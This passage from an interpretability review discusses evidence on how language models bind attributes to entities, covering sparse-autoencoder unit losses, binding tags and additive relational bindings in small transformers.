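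Wattenberg and Viégas call these arguments conjectural and ask for tests. The evidence since then is mixed. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether a sparse code for "yellow shovel" contains the code for "shovel" plus something for "yellow". They put 200 nouns into a fixed sentence, added up to five adjectives to each, and recorded which units were active on the noun. Typically 20 to 60% of the noun's original units switched off, and the share grew as they added adjectives. Sparse autoencoders trained on synthetic sums of known vectors could keep nearly all of the original units active.

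Matryoshka codes are meant to reduce feature absorption, in which a specific unit takes over from a general one, but they lost units at similar rates, so absorption may not explain the losses. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost units had been active in an earlier layer, so the model may already have used that information. The losses count against reading active units as a simple list of properties, but they don't show that the model binds by multiplication or that the units that take over are echoes.

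The evidence for tags is better. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) summarises experiments in which the tags lie in the same small region of the model's vector space across different tasks. Moving an entity's vector within that region changes which attribute the model pairs with it. Researchers can therefore find the region, even if a given tag contains no information about cups or colours. But tags don't fully explain how models pair entities with attributes. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied nine models on ten tasks and found that looking entities up by position becomes unreliable in the middle of a text, where the models also rely on two other mechanisms.

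Small transformers have learned simpler solutions. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* examines a two-layer model that answers questions about facts such as "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London." For each fact, the first layer writes an address, roughly the sum of a person vector and a relation vector, and stores the answer separately. The second layer finds the matching address. A plain sum is enough because each fact has its own place in the sequence, which works much like a slot.

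The model in *Order by Scale* stores the order of two items in their relative strengths, as if AB were 2a + b and BA were a + 2b. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* found units in sparse codes for this model whose activities track the order. A reader who checked only which units were active would miss the order. The same method would distinguish the two scenes of coloured shapes if red and square had double strength in one and blue and square had double strength in the other. But we could then no longer judge how red an object is from the activity of "red".
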